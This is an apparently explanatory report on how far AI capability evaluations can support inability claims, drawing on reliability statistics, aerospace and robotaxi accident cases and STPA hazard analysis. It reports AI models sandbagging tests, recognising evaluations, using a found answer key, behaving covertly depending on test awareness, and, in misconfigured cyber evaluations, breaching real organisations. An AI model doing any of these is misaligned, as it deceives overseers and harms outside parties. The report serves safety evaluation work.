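Test cases must also occur with the same probability as in real use, according to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022). Faster computers have made it practical to run large numbers of simulated tests. But Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, noted that once testers can run enough tests, the main doubt becomes whether the test set-up and the method of judging results are trustworthy. They also rejected a single numerical limit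 for all software, since the limit depends on the system and on the evidence engineers can collect.

### From clean runs to an inability claim

Suppose the model in the hospital example attacks each of the thirty simulated networks ten times and fails every time. If the 300 attempts are independent, the evaluators can put an upper bound of about 1 per cent on its success rate. But the model may fail repeatedly on one network for the same reason. If the ten attempts on each network always turn out alike, the evaluators have only 30 independent trials, and the bound rises to 9.5 per cent.

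An attacker who can keep trying is likely to succeed eventually, even if each try has only a 1 per cent chance of success. Butler and Finelli's formula for a program that processes many inputs also gives the chance of at least one success in k tries, 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, where p is the chance of success per try. If p is 1 per cent, the chance is 63 per cent after 100 tries, 95 per cent after 300 and 99.996 per cent after 1,000. To keep it below 5 per cent over 1,000 tries, p must be below about 1 in 19,500, and showing that would take about 58,000 test runs with no successes.

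This calculation may overstate the danger. If the model lacks a technique that the attack requires, the gang's thousandth try will fail like the first. Hospital staff may also stop the attack early, but they can't interrupt a gang that practises on its own copy of the hospital's software, so this limit applies only to some steps of an attack.

The larger problem is that evaluation tasks are not a random sample of attacks, because evaluators lack good records of attacks to sample from. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of a model that answers 60 per cent of a standard set of cybersecurity questions. Evaluators can predict a similar score on other questions from that set, but real attacks are not drawn from it. Likewise, the 3/n bound from the thirty networks applies only to networks the evaluators would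 have built by the same method.

Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can establish a lower bound on what a model can do but not an upper bound. If the model reaches the records server once, it has the ability, at least in those conditions. A claim that a model cannot do something, like the one in Goemans and colleagues' cyber template, needs an upper bound.

### Why a model may fail at something it can do

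A system may fail a test because evaluators used it badly. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5 per cent of a common type of memory flaw in CyberSecEval 2, a set of hacking tasks. Another project, Naptime, gave the same model better supporting software. According to Barnett and Thiergart, it then exploited 71 per cent of the flaws in a single attempt and all of them when it could try several times. Repeating the original test thousands of times would only have made the 5 per cent estimate more precise. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* similarly tells medical reviewers to ask how thoroughly a trial looked for side effects as well as how many patients it included.

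A model can also learn part of a skill during the task, from a manual it finds or from its own failed attempts. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model that narrowly fails every component of a dangerous task could still reach the necessary level this way. Evaluators who test each step separately, with a fresh start each time, might miss this learning.

Deliberate underperformance, which researchers call sandbagging, is harder to rule out. A model might do badly on a hacking test because a good score would lead its developer to restrict it. Some researchers propose training the model further on the task, so that it shows what it can do. Barnett and Thiergart think this might work for known kinds of vulnerability, where people can supply examples of success. It wouldn't work for undiscovered methods, because nobody has examples to train on.

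To underperform on purpose in tests, a model must be able to distinguish them from ordinary use, and there is evidence that recent models sometimes can. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) collects published measurements, including some by Anthropic's researchers. They found internal activity consistent with recognising a test in about 26 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, and in 16 per cent of a test of destructive coding, compared with under 1 per cent of real conversations that users had agreed to share. In roughly 9 per cent of transcripts from one evaluation, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that it might be in a test. Evaluators who only read what a model writes would probably miss many cases in which it recognises a test.

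A model that recognises a test won't necessarily fail it on purpose. In an incident that Anthropic reported in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which benchmark it was taking, found the answer key and used it, which makes a score too high rather than too low. The best evidence that recognition changes behaviour comes from work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI. A model acted covertly more often when researchers suppressed its reasoning about whether it was in a test, and less often when they introduced such reasoning. This concerns what the model chooses to do, and doesn't show that models hide abilities in tests like that of the thirty networks.

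Vishwarupe and colleagues measure the effect as the difference between a model's rate of some behaviour in test-like conditions and in conditions resembling ordinary use. In their worked example, a model schemes in 5 per cent of tests, and the developer claims it schemes in at most 10 per cent of real use. If tests suppress the behaviour by 20 percentage points, the real rate is 25 per cent and the claim is false. Averaging more test runs can't reveal this, because two models with the same average rate may have very different gaps between the two conditions.

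They also sort claims by how well they hold up under such a difference. "The model can do this in these conditions" still holds, because the model has done it. A claim that some behaviour stays below a threshold can turn out to be false if the model can suppress that behaviour in tests. One of their examples is a model concealing an ability, so claims of inability are among the most vulnerable. The audit they propose would directly compare the model's behaviour in tests and in ordinary use. But some tasks exist only as tests and have no ordinary use to compare with, and an attack on a practice hospital network may well be one of them.

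The size of the problem depends on how often the model recognises the particular tests behind a claim. In the worst case, the model would deliberately fail every test it recognised. If it recognised 26 per cent of tests, about 222 of 300 clean runs would still be informative, and the bound would rise from 1 to about 1.4 per cent. If it recognised 95 per cent, only 15 would be informative, and the bound would be 18 per cent. Tests of dangerous abilities may be easier to recognise than programming problems, so evaluators should measure the recognition rate on their own tasks.

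### What evaluators can do instead

Evaluators can set thresholds below the level that worries them, as Goemans and colleagues suggest, but choosing the margin is difficult. If a developer had worried about a model that could exploit half the flaws in CyberSecEval 2, a score of 5 per cent would have appeared to leave a tenfold margin, and better software alone would have erased it. Evaluators could base the margin on experience by retesting a year-old model with today's tools and measuring how much its score rises. That would be better than guessing, but future gains could be larger than past ones.

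For deliberate misuse, evaluators only have to draw out more of a model's capabilities than attackers could, and better access to the model helps them do so. Barnett and Thiergart suggest giving them a version without safety training, or letting them train the model specifically for the dangerous task. Evaluators with this access could plausibly outdo the hospital gang, but perhaps not a hostile state. They lose the advantage if someone steals the model's weights or the developer publishes them.

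Inability claims should also expire, because people keep finding better ways to use the same model. In the hospital example, the record for claim C-5 might set the claim to lapse after six months, or sooner if the developer gives the model new tools or somebody publishes a much better method of directing it. The developer would then have to repeat the evaluation or restrict the model. Confidence in an aircraft also changes as airlines accumulate flight experience each year, but an uneventful year makes engineers more confident, whereas a year of better attack tools should make evaluators less confident.

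When a model comes close to the threshold, or when nobody can justify the claim that it would fail, the developer can make a claim about safeguards instead. For example, "The model cannot attack a hospital's network" becomes "the service suspends any account that uses the model to scan a network without its owner's permission". The safeguard acts as an interlock, so the claim no longer depends on what the model could do with perfect prompting. Testers can check the new claim by posing as the attackers, which is a form of fault injection.

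A safeguard has to make harder judgements than a lock contact does, since a criminal may claim to be the hospital's own security tester. The 3/n rule also applies, so a safeguard that stops all 300 of the testers' attempts may still miss 1 in 100. But the developer can limit the number of attempts. If it closes the gang's account after ten, a 1 per cent miss rate gives the gang about a 10 per cent chance of success, compared with near certainty over 1,000 attempts. The developer also has to stop the gang from opening new accounts.

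Adding safeguards helps less than multiplying their miss rates suggests. Two filters that each miss 1 per cent of attacks will together miss 1 in 10,000 if their misses are independent, but 1 in 100 if they miss the same attacks. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 separately written versions of a program processed a million inputs, and several versions failed on the same input far more often than independence would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are difficult for everyone. An attack worded cleverly enough to pass one filter is probably difficult for the other, so developers have to test their filters together.

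## Why have systems that met their requirements still caused accidents?

Testers check a product against its requirements, so they will pass one that correctly carries out a bad requirement. In *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, Leveson studied five spacecraft accidents of the late 1990s and found that in most cases the parts had worked as specified, but their combined behaviour caused the accident. She also developed STPA, a hazard analysis method designed with such accidents in mind. According to the argument behind DO-178C, these accidents show what happens when requirements omit something needed for safety.

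Requirements can go wrong in at least three ways. The first is a wrong assumption, where engineers believe something false about the world when they write or grade a requirement. The second is a changed context, where the belief was true of an earlier product but is false of the new one. The third is a broken flow-down, where someone on the project knows the relevant fact but it never reaches the people who write the requirements one level below.

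### A hazard that Boeing classed as "major"

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than its predecessor. During design, Boeing's engineers found that the engines and their housings pushed the aircraft's nose up at a high angle of attack, meaning a steep angle to the oncoming air. Boeing responded by changing the aircraft's shape and adding a software function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), examined how Boeing had assessed MCAS.

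MCAS was active when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted. If the angle-of-attack reading from a single sensor passed a threshold, MCAS moved the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on their control wheels, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

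Boeing's assessors considered what would happen if MCAS acted when it shouldn't, a hazard they called "uncommanded MCAS". For normal flight they classed it as "major", which meant that it could reduce the pilots' control, remove a backup or add to their workload. Aviation has two higher classes, "hazardous" and "catastrophic". The "major" class depended on what the pilots would do, and Boeing told the NTSB about four of its assumptions:

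- Pilots will readily recognise the unwanted movement and can counter it by moving the controls in the normal way, without a special procedure.
- Countering it takes no exceptional skill or strength.
- Pilots will act immediately to relieve the extra force on the controls.
- Trained crews will follow the emergency procedures that they have memorised.

Boeing used these assumptions about pilot behavior for all its models, and they were consistent with FAA regulations and guidance. One FAA guide included the assumption that the pilot takes immediate action. An auditor could therefore have traced the assumption to an official source, but that source set out what manufacturers could assume and contained no evidence that pilots behave that way.

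Boeing tested pilots in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn and the nose drop, and felt the control column become heavier. Boeing wanted to study their response regardless of the cause, so it didn't simulate the faults that could trigger MCAS, such as a sensor giving a false high reading. In a real aircraft, that fault also makes the captain's control column shake to warn of a stall, and triggers alerts that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagree. Neither the simulator sessions nor the safety assessment that the NTSB reviewed included these effects. After Boeing revised MCAS in 2016 to work at lower speeds, pilots tried it in a simulator again, and its hazard classification stayed at "major".

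### The two crashes

A false sensor reading triggered MCAS on three known flights. On each, the left sensor read much higher than the right one.

| Flight | Difference between sensors | What the crew did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, the flight before the first crash | about 20° | countered several nose-down movements, switched off the stabiliser's electric motor, switched it on again, then off for good, and adjusted the stabiliser by hand | landed |
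| Lion Air 610, 29 October 2018 | about 20° | countered more than 20 nose-down movements in six minutes, the last few only partly | all 189 people on board died |
| Ethiopian Airlines 302, 10 March 2019 | about 59° | countered two movements, the first only partly, and switched off the motor; recorded data suggest that it was on again shortly before the crash | all 157 people on board died |

The NTSB found that the three crews responded differently and that none responded as Boeing had assumed. Even the crew that landed let several movements pass before switching off the motor, and had to work through separate checklists for airspeed and altitude. Their landing shows that recovery was possible, but Boeing had assumed that crews would recognise the problem and act at once.

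In November 2018, after the first crash, the FAA ordered a flight manual change that described the symptoms of a false sensor reading and told crews to switch the motor off and leave it off. Pilots still had to pick out the right procedure among the alerts. The Ethiopian crew did switch off the motor, but by then the aircraft was so far out of balance that they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level.

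### How the class weakened the requirements below it

Once the hazard was classed as "major", Boeing had to show that every system supporting MCAS met the safety requirements for that class. A higher class would have brought stricter requirements. The customary limits in aviation are about one failure in 100,000 flight hours for a major hazard, one in 10 million for a hazardous one and one in a billion for a catastrophic one. A single fault must also not be able to cause a catastrophe.

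Suppose, for illustration, that an angle-of-attack sensor gives a false high reading once in 200,000 flight hours. Whether that rate is acceptable depends on the severity class assigned to the failure.

| Class of the hazard | One sensor can trigger the function | Two independent sensors must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Major | passes | passes |
| Hazardous | 50 times over the limit | passes |
| Catastrophic | 5,000 times over the limit, and ruled out as a single fault | passes |

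The two-sensor design passes in every row because independent sensors would both fail in the same hour only about once in 40 billion hours. If the hazard is classed as "major", no safety requirement would make engineers add the second sensor. They can correctly link the hazard to its limit, the limit to the single sensor's failure rate, and the failure rate to test data.

Relying on pilots is a poor substitute for a second sensor. With the invented failure rate, crews would have to recover from all but 1 in 5,000 faults to keep crashes below one per billion flight hours. To demonstrate that with 95 per cent confidence, Boeing would have needed about 15,000 crews to face the fault in a simulator without a loss. No manufacturer could run that many sessions, so the hazard class depended on an assumption much stronger than any practical trial could support.

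The weakness had been known since at least 2002, when a joint study by the FAA and the industry reported that nobody had a method for estimating how likely people were to make errors when operating a particular design. The NTSB (2019) made seven recommendations to the FAA, including tools for testing assumptions about how pilots respond and a requirement that manufacturers consider every alert that might accompany a failure.

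*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, blames production pressure, Boeing's lack of openness and weak FAA oversight, as well as assumptions about pilots. One of its headings reads "MCAS Did Not Meet Its Own Design Requirements", so the aircraft is not a clear example of a system that met its requirements. However, both Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with FAA regulations. The committee took this as evidence that the regulations were flawed, since an aircraft certified under them had crashed twice in under five months.

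### A wet runway and a stopped robotaxi

Two other accidents came from wrong assumptions about the situation outside the vehicle. On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain. Its designers had to prevent the spoilers (panels that reduce the wings' lift) and reverse thrust from coming on in flight. The spoilers needed either weight on both main landing-gear legs or wheels spinning at over about 130 km/h, and reverse thrust needed weight on both legs. The pilots expected a crosswind and touched down on the right wheels first. The left leg took weight about nine seconds later, and until then the wheels slid on the water without spinning up. The logic kept the spoilers and reverse thrust off, as specified, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway, killing two people.

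Poland's investigating commission mainly blamed the crew's decisions after a warning of shifting winds, and listed the braking logic as a contributing factor. The logic had not malfunctioned. The designers had treated "weight on both legs or fast-spinning wheels" as equivalent to "on the ground", and the two do coincide in nearly all landings.

*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs an accident in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 from reports that the operator, Cruise, commissioned. A car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which hit her at about 30 km/h, ran over her and stopped. A twentieth of a second later it set off again to pull over, with her underneath, and dragged her about six metres. It stopped only because its software detected that a wheel was slipping.

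Cruise designed the pull-over as a safety measure. A car stopped in a traffic lane is dangerous and blocks other vehicles, so the software looked for a safer place to stop, which the industry calls a "minimal risk condition". This assumes that moving is safer than staying put. In this case the software had classified the crash as a side impact and lost track of the pedestrian, although her legs were visible on a camera. The engineers Cruise hired found no hardware or software failure, and Koopman calls the problem a functional insufficiency of the kind that SOTIF engineers look for.

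He also thinks the car could have avoided hitting her. A few seconds earlier, it had sped up while she was crossing its lane, which may have broken California's traffic rules, and it braked later than it could have. So it may not have met every requirement that applied to it. But it would have passed a test of the pull-over, because it did begin to pull over after a collision, as designed.

### Ariane 5: software that had worked before

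The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight, on 4 June 1996. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the unit that measured the rocket's position and movement ran software reused from Ariane 4. This software converted a value related to horizontal speed into a 16-bit number, which can't exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gains horizontal speed five times faster than Ariane 4, and the value became too large. The unit then shut down, as its specification required after any such error. The backup unit ran the same software and had failed a fraction of a second earlier, so the rocket lost its guidance.

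The engineers had looked for this kind of error. They found seven variables at risk but protected only four, to keep the computer's workload below 80 per cent. They left the other three alone because they believed the values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. This was true of horizontal speed on Ariane 4. The companies involved also agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the unit's requirements, so none of the unit's tests used it. The board concluded that a ground test with simulated signals from the new flight path would have exposed the fault.

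The rocket also had no use for the failed calculation after lift-off. The calculation lined up the instruments before launch, and on Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds into flight so that the crew could restart the countdown quickly if they halted it in the last seconds. The crew used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 has a different countdown, but the designers kept the function so that the two rockets would have the same software. Anyone tracing this function back to the Ariane 5 requirements should have found that none called for it to run after lift-off.

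The board praised the "completeness and traceability of documents" in the Ariane 5 programme, so poor record-keeping doesn't explain the accident. However, the source code didn't mention the reason for leaving the three variables unprotected, and outside reviewers had little chance of finding it among so many documents. The board advised future reviewers to examine the substance of arguments, not just check that someone had done the verification.

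### Mars Polar Lander: a known signal that nobody passed on

NASA's Mars Polar Lander disappeared while trying to land in December 1999. It had a magnetic sensor in each of its three legs to detect the ground, and its software had to shut down the engines within 50 milliseconds of touchdown so that the lander wouldn't tip over. As Leveson explains, engineers knew that the sensors gave a brief false signal when the legs unfolded, well above the surface. The requirements included protection against premature touchdown signals but didn't describe this one, so the programmers wrote no code to handle it. The software probably stored the false signal and acted on it 40 metres above the surface, where it began to use the sensor data. With the engines off, the lander would have hit the ground at 22 metres per second.

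No flight data confirm this account. In SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*, the review board's chairman called the evidence compelling but said that the board couldn't rule out other causes. The Mars Program Independent Assessment Team, which conducted a separate review, also judged the false signal to be the most probable cause.

The fault got past the tests as well as the requirements. NASA's *Probable Scenario for Mars Polar Lander Mission Loss (1998)* (2001) records that no test plan required verifying that the lander could ignore such signals. One system test might have revealed the problem by chance, but according to *Testimony of Thomas Young, Chairman of the Mars Program Independent Assessment Team*, the team had miswired the touchdown sensors for that test and didn't repeat it after correcting the wiring. A trace that recorded versions would have marked that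 result as out of date once the wiring changed.

*Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), by JPL, the NASA laboratory that managed the mission, includes a chart that maps the lander's system requirements to its flight software requirements. Engineers could have drawn up the same chart before launch.

Another NASA spacecraft, the Mars Climate Orbiter, was lost a few months earlier for a different reason. Its contractor supplied navigation data in English units, although the specification called for metric. The requirement was correct, but the data did not meet it, so this was a failure of verification.

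### Which of these could a trace have exposed?

Engineers could add each assumption to an ordinary trace as its own item and link it to whatever depends on it. The table shows what a trace might have revealed with and without this addition.

| Accident | What went wrong | Ordinary trace | Trace that includes assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 MAX | wrong assumption | nothing, because the links below the class could all be sound | no test of crews with the alerts switched on |
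| A320 at Warsaw | wrong assumption | nothing | perhaps, if someone had asked when an aircraft on the ground fails both conditions |
| Cruise robotaxi | wrong assumption | nothing | perhaps, if someone had asked when moving is worse than waiting |
| Ariane 5 | changed context | a function that Ariane 5 didn't need in flight | a speed limit that the new flight path would exceed |
| Mars Polar Lander | broken flow-down | a known false signal with no matching software requirement or test | the same |

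An ordinary trace is best at catching a broken flow-down, because the missing fact existed elsewhere in the project. Even then, an automatic check for empty cells might have found nothing, because the lander's software did have a requirement about premature touchdown signals. Only a reviewer who compared that requirement with the sensors' known behaviour would have seen that it was too vague.

Ordinary traces are worst at catching wrong assumptions, which caused the most deaths in these accidents. Boeing had written down its assumptions for the 737 MAX but had not tested them realistically. After the Cruise accident, staff discussing the pedestrian's path used phrases such as "insane hypothetical", which suggests that nobody would have thought to include a row for it in the trace beforehand.

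All these judgements benefit from hindsight. Someone who knows which assumption failed can easily picture it as a row in a table, but Boeing's engineers would have had hundreds of others to consider. A list of assumptions would have improved their chances of finding the one that failed, but wouldn't have guaranteed that they found it.

### Evaluations that were supposed to be isolated

Evaluators who test a model's hacking skills on practice systems assume that it can't reach anything outside them. In July 2026, AI developers discovered that this assumption was false for some of their own tests. In its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published in August, OpenAI concluded that its agents had probably carried out an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, from 11 to 13 July while taking part in a cyber evaluation. In an independent investigation published on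 26 August, METR counted about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated, about 700 of which took part in the attack.

Anthropic disclosed a similar problem on 30 July. According to the Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April.

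The chain from harm scenario to release decision has no obvious place for the assumption that the test network is isolated. Isolation is a property of the laboratory, while the scenario, claim, task and threshold all concern the model. A team could link all five items perfectly and still run the tasks on a network open to the outside. The scores would be unreliable, because the model would have had resources missing from the record. Worse, the test itself could cause the kind of loss it was meant to help prevent.

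A requirement can rest on an assumption that is wrong because the context has changed. Isolation that was good enough for earlier AI models might not be enough for more capable ones, much as Ariane 4's software was adequate only for Ariane 4. Years without an incident can also make people less careful. Leveson describes how the office in charge of the Titan rocket cut its monitoring of software because the software was "mature, stable, and had not experienced problems in the past". A wrong setting in that software later left a military satellite in a useless orbit.

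Isolation is fairly easy to test, unlike Boeing's assumptions about pilots. An evaluator can check whether a practice network has an outside connection, but nobody can run 15,000 crews through a simulator. A competent check might well have caught the misconfigured evaluations at Anthropic soon after April.

### Assumptions as traced items

Evaluators could start by giving each important assumption an identifier, a link to whatever depends on it, an owner and a test. The table does this for the hospital scenario and its thirty simulated networks. The details are invented.

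| Assumption | What depends on it | Owner | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-1: the simulated networks have no connection to outside systems | all thirty tasks, and permission to run them without safeguards | head of computing infrastructure | before each batch of runs, someone from another team tries to reach an outside address that the developer owns |
| A-2: the gang has no helper inside the hospital | scenario S-2 | author of the scenario | every six months, compare the scenario with investigators' accounts of real ransomware attacks |
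| A-3: an untrained operator adds nothing to what the model can do alone | claim C-5 | lead evaluator | give untrained volunteers the model and the same networks, and compare the results |
| A-4: the released model has the same tools as the tested one | the release decision | manager who approves the release | compare the two configurations on the day of release |

The owner should be one named person. On Ariane 5, project partners at several levels of contract jointly decided which variables to protect, and nobody seems to have had the job of checking that decision against the new flight path. Leveson found responsibility spread out in this way in all five of the accidents she studied. In the Titan case, investigators couldn't identify anyone who was responsible for the whole software process. For A-1, the owner has to be able to stop the evaluations, because a problem that the owner can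 only report may continue while others argue about the schedule.

The test should include the conditions most likely to make the assumption fail. Boeing's simulator sessions included no alerts, so they couldn't show that alerts confuse pilots. For A-3, volunteers who have an hour with the model would be a poor substitute for a gang with weeks to practise. The owner should also repeat the test when something relevant changes, as the Mars Polar Lander team should have done after correcting the wiring. For A-1, the owner would repeat it after any change to the network and when a more capable model arrives.

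Teams also need to decide beforehand what they will do if an assumption is false. If A-1 fails, they should stop the runs, warn anyone who might be affected and discard the scores. If A-2 fails, they need a new scenario and perhaps new tasks, but the existing results still hold for gangs without a helper.

A list of every assumption would be too long for anyone to read, and important ones would get lost, as they did in Ariane 5's documents. One way to choose is to ask whether the decision would change if a given assumption were false. If untrained operators add a little to the model's score but leave it far below the threshold, A-3 doesn't need a prominent place. If gangs often have a helper who knows the server's password, the thirty networks test the wrong skill, so A-2 belongs near the top.

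Teams overlook some of their own assumptions because they seem too obvious to mention. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board recommended searching the flight software and its supporting documents for unstated assumptions about the values that equipment would supply, then checking them against the limits on the equipment's use. It also recommended including people from outside the project in reviews. AI evaluators could similarly ask an outsider to examine each task's set-up and list everything that must be true for the score to support the team's claim.

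Some assumptions have no workable test. Evaluators can't find out, for example, whether a hostile state has private training data. They should still record what they assume, with "none" in the test column and the name of the person who accepted the risk. Whoever approves the release can then see that the decision depends on something nobody has checked.

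## Does STPA find hazards that other methods miss?

Engineers can only trace hazards and assumptions that somebody has identified, so every trace depends on how people look for them. Leveson's System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is one method for finding them. Its supporters claim that analysts who use it find hazards that older methods miss, and several researchers have proposed it for AI.

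### What the older methods look for

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers take each part of a system, list the ways it could fail and trace each failure forward to its effects. For the lift, they would note that a contact on a door lock could stick open, which would stop the car from moving, or stick closed, which could let the car move with the door open.

In fault tree analysis, engineers start from an unwanted event and work backwards to its causes. For example, a lift moves with a door open if a door is open and the motor wrongly has power. The motor wrongly has power if the main switch sticks or a lock contact sticks. Suppose the switch sticks on one trip in 10 million, a contact sticks on two in 10 million, and a passenger holds a door open on one trip in 100. Engineers add the chances joined by "or" and multiply those joined by "and", which gives three dangerous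 trips in a billion.

Leveson argues in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* that these methods miss accidents caused by interactions between parts that have not failed. In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) attribute this to analysing a system piece by piece. Engineers can calculate an engine's weight this way because each part weighs the same alone as in the engine. Analysing safety this way works only if parts behave the same alone as together, act independently and don't affect each other through feedback. They say these assumptions held well enough for older electromechanical systems, but don't hold for systems that depend heavily on software. The probability calculations also require events with stable probabilities, which Leveson and Thomas think software errors and human decisions lack.

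In one of their cases, a US Navy pilot aimed a dummy missile at the aircraft in front and fired it as part of a planned test. The designers had programmed the software to substitute another missile if the chosen one was badly placed. An antenna was in the dummy's way, so the software launched a live missile. In another case, a car rental company in Washington state had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. The device disabled cars while ferries were carrying them, and the ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived to clear the decks.

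An analyst who knew about the ferries could have drawn this case as a fault tree, since a box in the tree can hold any event. But nothing in the method prompts analysts to look for it. Scukanec and van Gaasbeek therefore say that fault trees, HAZOP and STPA all find dangerous failures, but only STPA finds dangers that involve no failure. This may underrate HAZOP, whose questions about functions apply whether or not a part has broken.

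Leveson also criticises the arbitrary choice of where to stop when working backwards. In 1995 an American Airlines crew approaching Cali, Colombia, typed "R" to select a navigation beacon called Rozo. The flight computer used that letter for a beacon near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards mountains. Leveson lists seven explanations, including a hurried crew, inconsistent charts, poor training and the lack of a worldwide standard for navigation databases. All of them fit the facts, so which one is named as the cause depends on who is investigating.

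### The four steps of STPA

STPA analysts treat safety as a problem of control. A controller, which may be a person, a team or a computer, acts on something and receives feedback about it. The controller has a process model, meaning its beliefs about what it controls. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) uses these terms to describe a lander crash like the probable loss of the Mars Polar Lander. The feedback was a false touchdown signal, which left the computer with a process model in which the spacecraft was already on the ground.

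The table follows one hazard through the four steps, using Leveson and Thomas's example of an airliner with automatic brakes.

| Step | What analysts write down | Example | Link they record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Losses and hazards | outcomes to avoid, and system states that could lead to them | loss: people die; hazard: the aircraft slows too little after landing | hazard to loss |
| 2. Control structure | who controls what, and with what feedback | the crew arms the brake computer, which commands the brakes and reads wheel speed | each controller's duties to the constraints that prevent hazards |
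| 3. Unsafe control actions | commands that would be dangerous in a given context | the armed computer doesn't brake after touchdown | unsafe action to hazard |
| 4. Loss scenarios | reasons why this could happen | the wheels slide on a wet runway, so the computer treats the aircraft as still airborne | scenario to unsafe action |

In the first step, Leveson and Thomas advise listing no more than about ten hazards. They also ban the word "unsafe", because each hazard must specify what unsafe means. Inverting a hazard gives a constraint, such as "the aircraft must slow by a set amount within a set time of landing".

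In the third step, analysts examine each control action under four headings. A controller might fail to provide the action, provide it when it is dangerous, provide it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stop it too soon or continue it too long. Leveson and Thomas call this list provably complete. Each entry under a heading has to state its context, since braking, for example, is dangerous during a normal take-off but necessary after landing. Analysts then turn each entry into a constraint on the controller.

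In STPA's fourth step, analysts look for reasons a controller might issue an unsafe command, such as a wrong belief, a flawed procedure or missing feedback. They also look for reasons a safe command might not take effect, such as a stuck valve.

Someone can follow the links from the wet runway to the deaths, or from the deaths to every scenario on the list. If an unsafe action links to none of the listed hazards, analysts should ask whether they have missed one. Unlike DO-178C, STPA is a method for producing safety requirements, including ones for pilots and managers.

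### A release board as the controller

This invented analysis covers an AI developer's release board, which decides whether customers may use a new model. The system consists of the developer and the service it runs. The hospital gang is outside it because the developer can't control the gang.

Loss L-1 is that patients die or are injured. Hazard H-1 is that people outside the company can use a model able to take over a hospital's network, without safeguards that would stop them.

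The board is the controller, its action is "approve release", and the feedback is the evaluation results. Sketching this control structure is enough to show that all the feedback comes from before the release, so the board has no regular source of information about a model once customers are using it.

Customers keep their access until somebody withdraws it, so the table lists approval as a standing permission rather than a single event, and the heading about duration applies to it.

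| Heading | Unsafe control action, leading to H-1 | Would a list of capability tests raise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | UCA-1: the board doesn't approve an update that repairs the safeguards, while users are getting past those of the model already on sale | no; the update may pass every test while it waits |
| Provided | UCA-2: the board approves a model that can take over a hospital's network and whose safeguards don't prevent this | yes, if the tasks and elicitation are good enough |
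| Wrong time or order | UCA-3: the board approves a dangerous model before evaluators have finished testing the final version | no; every completed test may show a low score |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | UCA-4: the board leaves its approval in force after a new tool has made the model dangerous | no; the scores were correct on the day |

Capability tests measure the model, but three of these four unsafe actions depend on what the board does with its information and when. An evaluation team could add hundreds of hacking tasks without identifying any of the three. Other engineering practices would expose some of them. A trace with version numbers would show that the final model had no results, and an expiry date on the inability claim would prompt the board to reconsider it.

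Each entry becomes a constraint that someone can check. For UCA-3, the board must not approve a release until the required evaluations of the final version are complete. An auditor can check this by comparing the dates of the evaluations and the approval. For UCA-1, the board must either decide on a safety update within a week or suspend the old model.

Analysts would then look for loss scenarios. These could lead to UCA-2:

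- Evaluators gave the model two hours per attempt, so it failed all thirty simulated networks, and the board believes that it can't carry out the attack.
- Testers found that rewording a request gets past the safeguards, but they told only the engineers who had built them.
- The board's rules let it approve a risky model if a competitor has already released a similar one.
- The chief executive has announced a launch date, and the board's members think they can't refuse.

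In a fifth scenario, the board correctly refuses the release, but a partner company that already hosts the test version gives its own customers access.

Only the two-hour limit calls for a change in the capability tests. The others call for a reporting line, a different rule, protection for members who vote against a release, and a way to confirm that a refusal has taken effect.

Suppose someone then suggests another unsafe action, the board withdrawing a model overnight while hospitals are using it to check prescriptions. This doesn't lead to H-1, so either the action is irrelevant or the list of hazards is incomplete. Here the list is incomplete, and the analysts should add the sudden loss of a service that patients depend on.

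An experienced manager might have thought of all this without STPA. The headings mainly help by making people ask about delay and duration as well as the obvious mistake. The analysis also doesn't establish whether the model can take over a network, which is the technical question in UCA-2. Somebody who understands attacks still has to think of the different ways to break in.

### Comparisons with other methods

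Leveson and Thomas claim that in every comparison with older methods, including FMEA, fault trees and HAZOP, STPA analysts found all the causes that users of those methods found and many more, at lower cost. They give no figures, but refer readers to talks at STPA workshops.

*Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) describes a project for the FAA in which specialists from aviation authorities and NASA learned STPA and tried it on real systems that had already gone through the standard process. The specialists found flaws that earlier teams had overlooked. Most of them also believed that STPA would have caught the 737 MAX's problems more reliably than current practice, though they already knew what those problems were.

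An appendix summarises 60 published uses of STPA in aviation. The table gives four of the comparisons, along with a pilot at Google that Mylius (2025) describes in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*.

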